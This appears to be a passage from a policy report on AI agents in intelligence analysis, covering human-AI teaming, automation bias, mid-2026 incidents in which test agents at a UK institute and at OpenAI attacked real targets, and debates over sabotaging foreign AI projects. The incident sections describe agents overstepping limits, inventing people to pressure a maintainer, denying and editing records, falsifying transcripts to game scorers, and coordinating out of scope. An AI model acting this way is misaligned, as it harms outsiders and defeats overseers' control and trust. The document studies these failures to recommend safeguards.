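Under the stricter filter, the agents flag 85% of the relevant items and only 0.5% of the others. Analysts can read the flagged items in under ten hours and find more relevant ones than they would by skimming, but the agents miss 1.5 relevant items a day instead of 0.5. The stricter filter may therefore suit routine research papers, but not signs that a military unit has acquired a model.

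A busy office is most likely to end up skimming, because the log will still list all 209 flags as reviewed by people. Ordinary accuracy figures won't expose the problem either, since an analyst who dismissed every flag without opening it would be right more than 95% of the time and would find nothing. Managers also need to test reviewers with planted items. Airports similarly insert images of weapons into luggage X-rays to see whether screeners notice them.

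The agents do make the reviewers' job easier in one way, by sorting the items so that the share of relevant ones rises from 0.1% to 4.5%. This should help reviewers stay alert. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in 2005 that people searching images missed 30% of targets when only one in a hundred images contained one, but 7% when half did. A share of 4.5% is still low enough for reviewers to miss relevant items.

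### Do people and AI do better together?

The case for pairing assumes that a person and an AI system will catch each other's mistakes. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone tested this idea in *Nature Human Behaviour* by combining the results of 106 experiments that each compared people alone, AI alone and the two together.

On average, the combinations of people and AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself, by 0.23 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. They fell short in tasks that involved a decision and did better in tasks that involved creating something, such as text, although few of the experiments tested creation. The combinations outperformed the better of the two when that was the people, and did worse when it was the AI. In an experiment on fake hotel reviews, for example, AI alone was right 73% of the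 time, people alone 55%, and the two together 69%, because the people couldn't tell well enough when to overrule the AI.

Those experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, so most used older kinds of AI. In a study published in 2025, Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues asked 991 people to forecast real events with the help of a language model. Those who had an assistant based on GPT-4 were 24–28% more accurate than those who had a much weaker model. In the main analysis, an assistant designed to be overconfident helped about as much as a good one, possibly because people benefited simply from having to discuss the question. The main comparison was with people who used the weaker model, so it doesn't show whether AI alone would have done better still.

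In a medical trial published in 2025, Ethan Goh and colleagues compared doctors who could use GPT-4, doctors who couldn't, and GPT-4 alone. The 92 doctors decided how to treat patients in simulated cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those who couldn't, but GPT-4 alone did about as well as the doctors who used it.

Supporters of AI in intelligence tend to cite results from the field. Fortune (2024) described a Silicon Valley contractor's AI-assisted search for people and companies involved in the Chinese fentanyl trade. The search found twice as many companies and 400% more people than human-only analysis had. This suggests that AI widens a search considerably, but the counts don't measure accuracy, since a search with looser criteria would also produce more names.

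None of these results comes from a controlled test of intelligence analysts working on classified material, and today's models are much stronger than GPT-4. If the pattern in the 2024 review holds, human checks will increasingly worsen results on tasks where AI is clearly better than people, such as marking a model's answers to mathematics problems. The CIA could leave those tasks to agents and check their work occasionally.

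The question about the Chinese military, by contrast, has no known answer to check against, and China may have planted some of the evidence. Nobody knows whether an analyst or an AI system would answer it better, so there is no good basis yet for handing it to AI. Scores for people alone, agents alone and both together would gradually provide that basis.

### Automation bias

People who work with a usually reliable machine tend to trust it more than they should, even when other evidence contradicts it. Psychologists call this automation bias. It can lead someone to follow bad advice, or to overlook a problem because the machine raised no alarm.

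Linda Skitka and colleagues showed the second effect in 1999 with students doing a simulated flying task. All of them had accurate instruments, and some also had an automated aid that announced most events. The students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while those without it missed 3% of the same events, because they kept watching the instruments.

Better AI can make people less careful. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave 181 recruiters AI recommendations of differing quality and found that those with the better AI put in less effort and judged candidates less accurately. As the CIA's assistants improve, analysts will find fewer mistakes in their drafts and have less reason to look for them.

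Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft, a task they chose because it resembles military decisions. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too heavily, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew more. A short course on AI tools could therefore lead new officers to rely on them too heavily if it taught just enough to make them feel confident.

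A rival can exploit this tendency. According to SCSP, speakers at the April conference worried that people would believe a confident AI system even if an adversary had poisoned its information. For example, if an agent fluently summarised a misleading Chinese paper, an analyst who read only the summary would miss the odd details that might have made her suspicious.

An analyst can reduce the danger by writing down her own estimate before she opens the agent's draft. If the two differ widely, she has a reason to return to the evidence. This takes a few minutes and leaves a record of what she thought without the agent's help. The draft could also begin with the evidence against its conclusion. Neither practice will last if managers reward analysts only for the number of reports they finish.

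### What faster work could cost

The strongest argument for the CIA's plan is that there is far more material than people can read. The NSA already uses software to identify speakers and translate more than 90 languages, so its analysts can concentrate on a small part of the millions of messages it intercepts, according to The Cipher Brief. A unit that follows seven or more Chinese developers would face the same problem with papers, code and job adverts. Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, warns in *Software-Defined Intelligence* that American intelligence could become obsolete before it notices unless it changes how it works.

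But fast drafting shortens only part of the process. An analyst may receive a machine's findings in seconds and then wait hours or days for other agencies to comment and for managers to approve the text. If an assessment takes 40 hours, ten for drafting and 30 for coordination and review, an assistant that cuts the drafting to one hour reduces the total only to 31. To save much more, the agency would have to shorten the review, which is where people are supposed to catch the assistant's errors.

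Agencies already differ on how much checking is enough. Wayne McCool, a retired CIA executive, told the April conference that analysts should experiment freely but keep unrefined AI output away from policymakers. In imagery work, however, some AI-generated products already reach senior policymakers with very little human involvement, according to The Cipher Brief. That may be fine for a count of aircraft on a runway, which someone can check against the photograph, but a judgement about a foreign government's intentions is much harder to verify.

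Analysts may also lose the skills they need to check the agents' work. A 2025 study of colonoscopies in Poland by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues illustrates the risk. Before their clinics introduced AI, doctors found growths that can turn into cancer in 28.4% of examinations. After they had got used to working with AI, they found them in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it. The study was observational, so something else may have caused part of the drop.

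Beginners may be more at risk than experts. In an experiment Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin reported in January 2026, 52 software developers learned to use an unfamiliar programming tool. Those with an AI assistant scored 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. The developers who asked the assistant to explain things learned more than those who let it write the code.

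SCSP reports that the CIA hopes AI will free officers from routine sifting so that they have more time for critical thinking and mentoring. This is plausible for experienced analysts. But new analysts learn what an ordinary Chinese research paper or procurement notice looks like partly by sifting through hundreds of them, and the agency will need some of these analysts to supervise AI agents in ten years. It could have junior staff do part of the sifting without AI, although this would be slower.

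Finally, agents tend to make the same mistakes as one another. If two analysts each miss 10% of relevant items independently, both will miss only 1% of them. Two copies of one model with the same instructions will mostly miss the same items, so the second copy adds little protection. If the model misunderstands one Chinese military term, the error could appear in every assessment the agency produces in a week.

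Ellis wants the CIA to use several suppliers so that the "whims of a single company" can't restrict what it does, according to Government Executive. Using models from different companies also reduces shared errors somewhat, but their mistakes are still correlated. Shashwat Goel and colleagues found in 2025 that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved, and that AI judges gave higher marks to models similar to themselves. This could affect the CIA's studies of Chinese models, because US agencies believe several Chinese developers trained their models on the answers of American ones. An American model grading a Chinese one may miss mistakes it would also make and rate the Chinese model too highly, so people should grade at least some of the answers themselves.

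## When a government body's test agents acted without permission

An agent with tools and an internet connection can do harm before anyone reads its work. This nearly happened in July 2026 at Britain's AI Security Institute, which does testing similar to what the proposed agency would do. During a hacking exercise, some of the institute's agents targeted real people and organisations that had nothing to do with the test.

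### The runs of 25–28 July

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a routine exercise to compare an existing cyber range, a simulated network built for hacking tests, with a new one. The institute tested seven models on the two ranges in 122 runs. In each run, an agent had to break into the simulated network and retrieve a piece of protected data, working alone over many steps.

The institute removed two protections to measure the most the models could do. It gave the agents live internet access so they could download tools, as a real attacker would. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity. The prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, according to OpenAI (2026), but it set no rules for using the internet.

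Most runs went as planned, but in ten, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test. The worst sequence came from Mythos 5, an Anthropic model available only to selected organisations. Its agent found a project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and apparently mistook it for part of the exercise. It submitted malicious code, then invented several people and used them to press a real maintainer to accept it. When someone warned publicly that the code was malicious, the agent denied it and edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A timeline from the institute's technical report, reproduced by the software developer Willison (2026), covers 34.5 hours.

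The maintainer refused the code. A wary member of the public opened it in a sealed environment meant for suspicious files. The institute found no real-world harm, but said several attempts came close and that human vigilance, not a technical barrier, had stopped them.

The agents also influenced one another. One left public messages for other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used what it had left. OpenAI said its model GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access key that another company's agent had left in public.

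On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes, and within about an hour they had stopped the runs and isolated the machines. But the unauthorised activity had started on 25 July, and nobody had been watching the runs live. Later on 28 July, the institute cut off all its users' access to the models under test and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre, according to Out-Law's *UK security body confirms 'unprompted' cyber attacks by AI agents*.

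The institute thinks the difficulty of the task contributed to the misbehavior. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that it couldn't succeed within the rules. But other agents misbehaved even with the instructions they needed, so the faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people, because earlier models hadn't seemed to need that instruction.

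Such an instruction might not have been enough. In October the institute published experiments in which it gave Mythos 5 a summary of the July run and let the model continue. The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026) reports that the model attacked just as often when researchers edited the summary to say the target was a real person unconnected with the test. Sometimes it agreed that an attack would be harmful and then attacked anyway. It also wrongly concluded that real targets were simulated, but never the reverse. The institute calls this "motivated reasoning".

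After the incident, the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests and promised tighter internet controls, monitoring that can block an action during a run, and better-designed tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says the institute had made these changes with the National Cyber Security Centre's help by 1 October and could resume most evaluations.

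### The Hugging Face intrusion

Earlier in July, a much larger group of agents had attacked Hugging Face from inside a test at OpenAI. Two staff members from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI studying what had happened. OpenAI set the scope of their inquiry and could redact confidential material.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a hacking benchmark and meant to keep them apart. But the agents all installed software through one shared service, and some found that they could leave messages there. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the resulting message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

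Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they looked for ways to trick the automated scorer into giving them a pass. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check their transcripts for signs of cheating, but as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set it up to do so.

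The agents divided the work. One coordinator gave out roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and other agents passed on parts of their tasks. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator. Recruiters persuaded agents with little budget left to run experiments that could ruin their own chances but would help the group. Once the attack was under way, more than 90% of the 533 agents already established on the board joined it, although they acknowledged in their reasoning that it was out of scope.

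METR thinks the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, so an agency that runs many agents at once can't assume a barrier is strong enough just because it stopped one agent. It also can't treat the agents' failures as separate accidents, since one agent's discovery redirected hundreds of others within hours.

### What an 8% rate would mean

In the British tests, 10 of 122 runs went wrong, or about 8%. At that rate, an agency making 1,000 runs a day would have about 82 bad runs a day and 30,000 a year. If the agency took three days to notice, as the institute did, it would have had nearly 250 bad runs by then.

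That number is too uncertain for an agency to plan around. With only 122 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 14%. Even that range assumes the runs were independent, which they weren't entirely, because some agents used what earlier ones had left behind.

The rate also varies widely between models. GPT-5.6 Sol took both of its actions in a single run, so the other nine bad runs were Mythos 5's. Later tests found similar differences. Before OpenAI released its newer GPT-6 Astra, the institute tested it in a fully simulated environment, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the results. Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (2026) reports that Anthropic restarted several models from the same point in the July transcript.

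| Test | What counted | Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| July runs, live internet | Any unsanctioned action | Mythos 5 | 21% (9 of 43) |
| | | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3% (1 of 35) |
| | | Five other models | 0% (0 of 44) |
| Simulated internet | A completed attack through someone else's software | GPT-6 Astra | 29.2% |
| | | GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% |
| | | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| Replays from one point in the July run | Starting the GitHub attack | Mythos 5 | 83% |
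| | | Three other models | 0–13% |

The 83% is how often Mythos 5 attacked once it had reached a particular situation, not how often it reached that situation. The zeros don't rule out misbehavior, since a model that misbehaves in 7% of runs would still have about a one in 25 chance of not misbehaving in any of 44 runs.

The number of bad runs also depends on the kind of work. Deceiving a programmer would do little to help an agent translate research papers. If 20 of the agency's 1,000 daily runs were hacking tests like the British ones and the rest were harmless, the 8% rate would produce one or two bad runs a day.

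An agency would have to measure the rate for its own tasks, and again whenever it changed models. Those measurements could be too low, because models may behave better when they notice they are being tested. The institute and Anthropic disagree about whether that or training explains why newer models behaved better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

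At this volume, even a good model needs external safeguards. If only one run in 1,000 went wrong, that would still be one a day. If network controls stopped 99% of those, one would get through about every 100 days.

### Is an AI agent like a mole?

Melissa Graves, who teaches intelligence studies at The Citadel, a military college in South Carolina, thinks intelligence services should treat this as a problem for counterintelligence, the work of protecting a service from spies and disloyal insiders. In *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, an essay for the law and security publication Lawfare, Graves (2026) argues that a service puts an AI system in an insider's position when it gives the system access to secrets, discretion over how to do its work, and influence over what the institution sees. She doesn't claim that AI systems are spies.

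Graves is concerned with an agent that has legitimate access and seems to work properly. She leaves out ordinary failures such as invented facts, which are a problem of accuracy, and holes in the software, which are a problem of cybersecurity. Before an analyst opens the morning brief, the agent she describes has already chosen which reports to include and which to treat as noise. She compares it to Kim Philby, who ran the anti-Soviet section of Britain's MI6 while working for Moscow. Philby stole secrets and also influenced what his colleagues believed about the Soviet Union.

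The comparison works well for concealment. Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow from inside FBI counterintelligence, and the bureau caught him only after a Russian source provided evidence. Aldrich Ames passed polygraph tests at the CIA while selling secrets. The British agent likewise hid traces of its activity on GitHub, and METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it examined. These falsifications were small trials, and in the cases METR saw, they were meant to fool the automated scorer rather than people.

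The comparison with Ames works badly for motive. Ames lived far beyond his salary, which gave investigators a lead. The July agents had no foreign paymaster and were pursuing the goals their operators had set. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls this "genie behavior", after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher never intended. Because there is no secret loyalty to uncover, a service that wants to prevent this behavior has to examine the task and the permissions it gave the agent.

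The AI case is worse in one respect, because a service might have one Philby but could run a thousand copies of a model with the same fault. But engineers can pause a model, copy it and replay the moment it went wrong, whereas nobody could rerun Philby's career to see what he would do if he believed he was unobserved. Anthropic can also translate some of a model's internal activity into words. Graves reports that this method suggested two of Anthropic's models suspected they were being tested more often than their answers showed. She argues that a service that could inspect its agents but chose not to would struggle to defend that choice later.

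Neither July incident involved an agent that slanted an intelligence assessment, so Graves's greatest fear remains plausible but has no known case. Her practical advice is still sound. A counterintelligence officer would record which agents handled which data and which reports they helped write, and would vet each model again after every update, as services do periodically with cleared staff. If an agent later proved unreliable, repairing the model would not correct estimates already sent to a president, but the service could use the records to find and reopen the judgements the agent had shaped.

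### When the model under study affects the agents

An agency that studies hostile models also has to let its agents read what those models write. A Chinese developer that expected American tests could train its model to hide instructions in its answers for the agent grading them. That agent might then score the model's dangerous skills too low, and the agency would underestimate the model.

Nobody appears to have reported a rival's model doing this to a government's agents, but the July incidents make it more believable. With no hostile state involved, agents changed course after reading what other agents had left behind, even when they ran on different companies' models. The institute also caught one agent planting hidden instructions where other AI systems might find and obey them.

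The agency could suffer more lasting damage if it trained its own agents on a rival model's answers, perhaps to help them recognise that model's work. The answers could carry a hidden trigger, of the kind Fist described, into the agency's systems. The Institute for Progress (IFP) says such hidden behaviour survived standard safety training in a 2024 experiment. The institute proposes a new government office with a $250 million pilot, in which one team would try to plant triggers in American models and another would try to stop them.

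Developers say that agents are getting better at resisting planted instructions, and OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra does so significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol. That is the company's assessment of its own product, and an agent that resists planted instructions can still go beyond what it was authorized to do. In the British simulation, with the filters off, Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more than four times as often as Sol.

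Several precautions would take little effort. Ordinary software can grade any test that has a fixed right answer. If an agent has to read a rival model's text, the agency can deny the agent all other access and accept only a score from it. The agency can then delete the agent so nothing it read carries over into the next job. Staff can also mix in answers they have already graded to check whether the agent's grades drift. The agency should keep a rival model's output out of the training data for its working agents.

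### Tests with the protections removed

The main counterargument is that the institute created the conditions for the incident by switching off the filters and giving the agents internet access. The institute says there is no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. Anthropic says its internal systems would have flagged the conduct immediately. Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the set-up. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* warns against treating 10 in 122 as a failure rate for commercial products.

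This is a good answer for a company that wants to know whether its office assistant will attack third parties, but it is much less reassuring about the proposed agency, which would often have to work in the same conditions. Testers can't measure a hostile model's full capabilities while filters restrict it, and the agency's own agents would have privileged access to sensitive systems. The institute itself concluded that harm may come from capable agents in internal research settings, as well as from people who misuse public models.

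A mistake can also remove protections. Irregular, a company that tests models for OpenAI, told its agents that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it to them. The exercise's made-up target happened to share its name with a real website, and the model broke into the real one. Better intentions would not have prevented this, because the model, according to OpenAI, appeared to take the site for part of the simulation.

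### Which safeguards the evidence supports

The July incidents strongly support isolating test agents, but the isolation has to be real. In the British runs, the damage came through the internet connection that staff had deliberately left open. No agent tried to break out of its sandbox into the institute's other systems. At OpenAI, the gap was a shared service that wasn't designed to keep its users separate. An agency should therefore start with no outside connection, give each agent its own copy of any service it needs, and have someone try to reach the outside world from inside the sandbox before the first run.

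Permissions should cover only what the task requires. The British agents needed to download tools, which they could have done without being able to open accounts or send email. A fixed collection of approved tools would probably have been enough for most of the exercise, though it would have made the exercise less realistic. The institute now requires staff to justify internet access each time. Written limits help less. After the institute told Astra that only the listed local systems were in scope, the model still occasionally completed attacks on simulated targets outside that list.

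Investigators used logs to reconstruct both incidents, but the falsified transcripts at OpenAI show that an agency should keep its records on a system its agents can't reach. It also needs the means to analyze them. METR spent about $400,000 in free computing credits on its analysis and relied heavily on AI agents that it called "often-unreliable". After the Hugging Face attack, METR urged companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers examine the worst, according to The Decoder. An agency that also logged near misses could spot a faulty model before it did damage.

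A named supervisor is most needed when an agent asks for permission. In the British simulation, Astra often asked before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement. Help Net Security reports that Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that probably no human had answered. If no person answers, the agent's software should block the action.

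A supervisor can't read everything. The OpenAI agents produced about 14,000 messages and files a day, which would take almost 39 hours to read at ten seconds each. Supervisors need automatic alarms for particular actions, such as opening an outside account or messaging a stranger, and the authority to stop every run at once, as the British staff did.

Agencies also need a way to warn outsiders. The institute worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left and notify the people the agents had approached. A secret agency could not do that without revealing what it was testing, so it should decide before its first run who will contact outsiders and how much they may say.

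## Proposals to act against hostile models

Once an agency knows that a foreign model is dangerous, the possible responses range from a public warning to an air strike. A mid-level official can approve the mildest, while only the president could realistically order the most severe.

### Five degrees of countermeasure

The mildest response is to warn likely victims and repair the software that the model might attack. The NSA, the FBI and CISA can publish warnings on their own authority. CISA can also order civilian federal agencies to install a fix by a deadline, but it has no general power to make private companies do the same. The rival can learn from a warning what American intelligence has noticed, and attackers can learn from a fix where the flaw was. Repair is still a sensible place to start because it is useful even if the intelligence was wrong.

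The US government can also restrict the use of a model. It can do this quickly in its own departments, but to keep a model out of private business it needs a new law or the Commerce Department's powers over risky foreign technology. The department used those powers in 2024 to ban sales of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus program. A ban protects Americans from faults and hidden triggers in a model they might have installed, but it doesn't stop a foreign attacker from using the same model against them.

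A stronger measure is to cut off accounts and computing power. AI developers and cloud companies can close a suspicious account within minutes under their own terms of service, though they will sometimes shut out an honest customer. Limits on chips require government action. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips in other countries. The Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote that rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, so the department that issues an order may not be the one that decided on it. Such limits also encourage a rival to make its own chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, China was ordering few of the best Nvidia chips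 it may still buy because it was developing its own. He thought the Chinese chips were probably many years behind.

A cyber operation disrupts the machines that run the model. If the machines are in the United States, the FBI can ask a judge for a warrant, as it did in the winter of 2023–24 to remove Chinese state hackers' malware from hundreds of American routers. If they are abroad, the job would usually fall to Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, with approval from the president or the secretary of war, or to an intelligence agency under the law on covert action. These operations can be narrow, as in 2018, when Cyber Command took a Russian propaganda company offline around the American midterm elections, according to press reports. They can also cause damage far beyond their target. Russian military intelligence aimed the NotPetya malware at Ukraine in 2017, but it spread to companies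 around the world and did an estimated $10 billion of damage.

The most severe option is a physical attack on a data centre or chip factory. People would probably die, and a data centre might also serve banks and hospitals. China has nuclear weapons and could treat the attack as the start of a war. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) points out that keeping a safe copy of a model's weights is fairly easy, so destroying a data centre may only stop the owner from using or improving the model for a while.

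If a rival runs an unreleased model on its own machines, bans and account closures cannot stop it from using the model, and limits on chips mainly affect what it trains next. The remaining options are defensive repairs, cyber operations and force. Most of the debate over countermeasures is therefore about whether cyber operations or force could ever be worth the risk.

### Smith's response team for rogue agents

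In early 2026 Rick Smith, chief executive of the Taser maker Axon, called for a "Super-Intelligence Response Team" in *The AI Kill Switch is Dead*. He was responding to OpenClaw, free software that lets anyone run an AI agent on a home computer. OpenClaw agents mostly relied on models that run in the cloud, such as Claude, so a model's developer could still cut the agents off. Smith expected that within one or two years similar agents would run on open-weight models, perhaps Chinese ones with hidden instructions. If 100,000 copies went rogue on private machines, no company could switch them off.

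His team would be small and would belong to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, or to a new body. In an emergency, officials and company engineers would work under a "Hybrid Command", which raises questions about whose interests the engineers would serve. The team's "Hunter AIs" would patrol the internet to find and neutralise groups of rogue agents. The heads of the main AI companies would take part in regular drills for a breakout. A hotline would connect the team with a Chinese counterpart so the two could contain a rogue system together.

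Smith focuses much more on agents that nobody controls any longer than on models that a state uses. He mentions Chinese models as a possible source of rogue agents, but treats the Chinese government as a partner in stopping them. This partnership would make no sense if the Chinese military had launched the agents on purpose, because a call on the hotline would tell the attacker what the Americans had detected. The drills and the close contact with company engineers would also be useful against a state.

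Smith's evidence is weak. His main example of an agent out of control is a story about a user who told an agent to save the environment and was locked out of his accounts until a friend unplugged the server. Smith says it is secondary whether every detail of such stories is true. The incidents at OpenAI and UK AISI in July are much better evidence that agents can attack outsiders, but those agents ran on machines that their operators controlled and could shut down. Nobody appears to have reported a large group of rogue agents that had no operator to switch them off.

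Hunter AIs would also have to enter other people's computers, many of them abroad, and even accurate hunters could stop far more harmless agents than malicious ones. Suppose a million people each run one agent at home and 100 of the agents are malicious. If the hunters judged 99% of both kinds correctly, they would stop 99 malicious agents and almost 10,000 harmless ones. One reader who replied to Smith worried that a hunter might shut down critical infrastructure because of a false alarm.

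Something similar happened on a small scale in 2003, when somebody released Welchia, a worm that broke into computers to delete another worm, Blaster, and install Microsoft's patch. It generated so much traffic while looking for machines to repair that it slowed the internal network of the US Navy and Marine Corps.

Another reader doubted that a team led by people could keep up with agents that copy themselves. He suggested slowing them down beforehand, for example by limiting access to the most powerful models and requiring proof of identity for some uses. These measures could work for models that companies keep on their own servers, but not for the downloaded models that worry Smith most.

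### The argument that sabotage deters

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) was written by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco; Eric Schmidt, who also worked on the Hoover plan; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI and is now Meta's chief AI officer. They expect states to keep one another from building superintelligence (AI that is far better than people at nearly all mental tasks) by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return.

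The argument needs six premises:

1. A state that built superintelligence, or lost control of it, would threaten its rivals' survival.
2. The rivals would rather sabotage the project than live with that threat.
3. They could see the project in time.
4. They could set it back, and do so again whenever it recovered.
5. The builder would know which step would provoke sabotage and would believe the threat.
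6. Sabotage would not lead to a wider war.

If all six claims are true, trying to build superintelligence is a waste of money and each side holds back. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains that mutual deterrence is attractive because it would slow both sides down, whereas in a race each side's progress pushes the other to go faster.

Rivals may not feel threatened enough to sabotage each other's AI projects. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford accepts only for the sake of argument that AI could let one state dominate the world. Leaders who doubt this have little reason to risk a war over a data centre. China trails the US by several months in most estimates, and has visibly responded by training more models and, according to US agencies, distilling American ones. Harris and Harris write that security professionals told them privately of low-level Russian and Chinese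 industrial sabotage on American soil, but give no public evidence that AI projects were the target.

A very large data centre is hard to hide, but outsiders can't easily tell whether it is serving customers or training a dangerous model. The strategy therefore calls for more openness about data centres. This would help a rival judge when to hold back, but could also help it plan an attack.

**Would sabotage work more than once?** The effect depends on how often attacks succeed and how quickly the victim recovers. Let *p* be the chance that an operation succeeds, *d* the months of progress it destroys, and *t* the months between operations. On average the project then moves at this fraction of its normal speed:

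speed = 1 − (*p* × *d*) / *t*

Suppose an attacker can try every six months, succeeds half the time, and sets the project back three months with each success. The project then runs at 1 − (0.5 × 3) / 6 = 75% of its normal speed, so a year's work takes 16 months. Each successful attack would have to destroy a year of progress to stop the project at the same success rate.

Harris and Harris say some attacks could disable a multi-billion-dollar site for six months on a budget of $20,000. An attacker who could repeat one every six months would halt the project. But Harris and Harris also say that fixing the weakness would cost a few hundred thousand dollars, and any owner would pay that after the first attack, if not before. The fix lowers *p*, and the attacker has to find another weakness. Stuxnet, which most experts believe the United States and Israel wrote, damaged about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges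 around 2010, and Iran replaced them within months.

*Against racing to AGI* argues that if AI projects became highly resistant to hacking and other sabotage, deterrence would depend solely on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable. A country that wanted to stop a rival's project would have to choose between doing nothing and starting a war.

Wildeford notes that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line, because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but AI development has no line as obvious. A government might object to AI systems that do AI research without people, but companies automate that research gradually, so two governments could argue for months about whether one of them had gone too far. *Refining MAIM*, an analysis from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says deterrence requires a clearly communicated red line and a credible commitment to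 penalise anyone who crosses it. It concludes that the MAIM proposal in its current form doesn't meet the conditions for stable deterrence.

The weakest premise may be that the victim would treat sabotage as limited. A company that finds intruders in its data centre can't immediately tell whether they came to steal a model, slow its training or prepare for a war. Governments would have to guess, probably when they already distrusted each other. In December 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said that Washington was not pursuing China's "strangulation" and that he thought the Chinese understood this, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). A campaign against China's most important technology companies would make his assurance hard to believe.

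Governments would also be under more pressure to act on weak evidence than in the nuclear case, because sabotage works better early, before the rival has finished its model or improved its security. A nuclear power, by contrast, gains little by striking first if its enemy can still strike back.

### The authors' replies

Hendrycks and Khoja answered the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (September 2025). They argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an advantage nobody could overcome. Threats of sabotage are therefore likely whether or not anyone recommends them, and they think the useful question is how to make the resulting stand-off stable. The original strategy suggested that states agree on which responses count as more severe than others, build data centres far from cities and let rivals see more of what happens inside them, and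 it treated physical attacks as a last resort.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) partly supports them. It says a regime of this kind may arise by default. For the regime to be stable, each side would need enough visibility into the other's projects and enough ability to sabotage them, but governments could deliberately increase both.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks sabotage can be ruled out, since states have often attacked their rivals' weapons programmes. It is a weaker answer to Wildeford and MIRI, because states might sabotage each other for years without deterring anyone. Iran, for example, kept enriching uranium after Stuxnet. To make their case, supporters of deterrence would need to name a line that both governments could recognise and explain why a state that did not cross it could expect its rival to leave it alone.

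### Denial inside a national project

Jeremie and Edouard Harris run Gladstone AI, a company that works on the national security risks of AI. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, they spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including special forces operators, intelligence professionals and researchers at the leading AI companies. They studied how the US government could support a project to build superintelligence and keep China from stealing or crippling it.

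They say such a project would actively delay China's progress, secure American AI research against theft, and only then push towards a superintelligence that people could control. The delaying effort would use some of the US security agencies' most powerful tools. It would include "AI-powered denial capabilities", but redactions hide what these are. The phrase could mean a tool that blocks intrusions or one that disables Chinese data centres, so readers can't judge whether the benefits would justify the danger.

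Harris and Harris want offensive operations "from day one". The operators they interviewed said that nobody knows whether a capability works until someone uses it against a real adversary. They have a point, since a cyber tool that works in a laboratory may fail on an unfamiliar network. But such operations amount to testing weapons on a nuclear power in peacetime, and China could not tell a test from the start of a campaign.

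They admit that delaying China risks escalation, but reply that the current path is dangerous too. They argue that anyone who tries to build what amounts to a superweapon will provoke rivals, and they expect that if a private company comes close, China will steal its weights and sabotage its machines. This shows that both paths carry risks, but not that the risks are equal. Their argument relies heavily on the claim that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American labs, and much of the evidence for that claim comes from unnamed sources.

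The proposal is more cautious about using AI itself. It warns that a denial capability is useless if it behaves unpredictably or follows its instructions in ways that cause serious side effects. It calls for the project to build the "narrowest possible tools" until someone solves the problem of controlling superintelligence. It also calls for a chain of command like the one for nuclear weapons, so that no person or small group could use the technology unchecked. The Energy Department would probably oversee the project, with help from agencies including Cyber Command, the NSA and the CIA.

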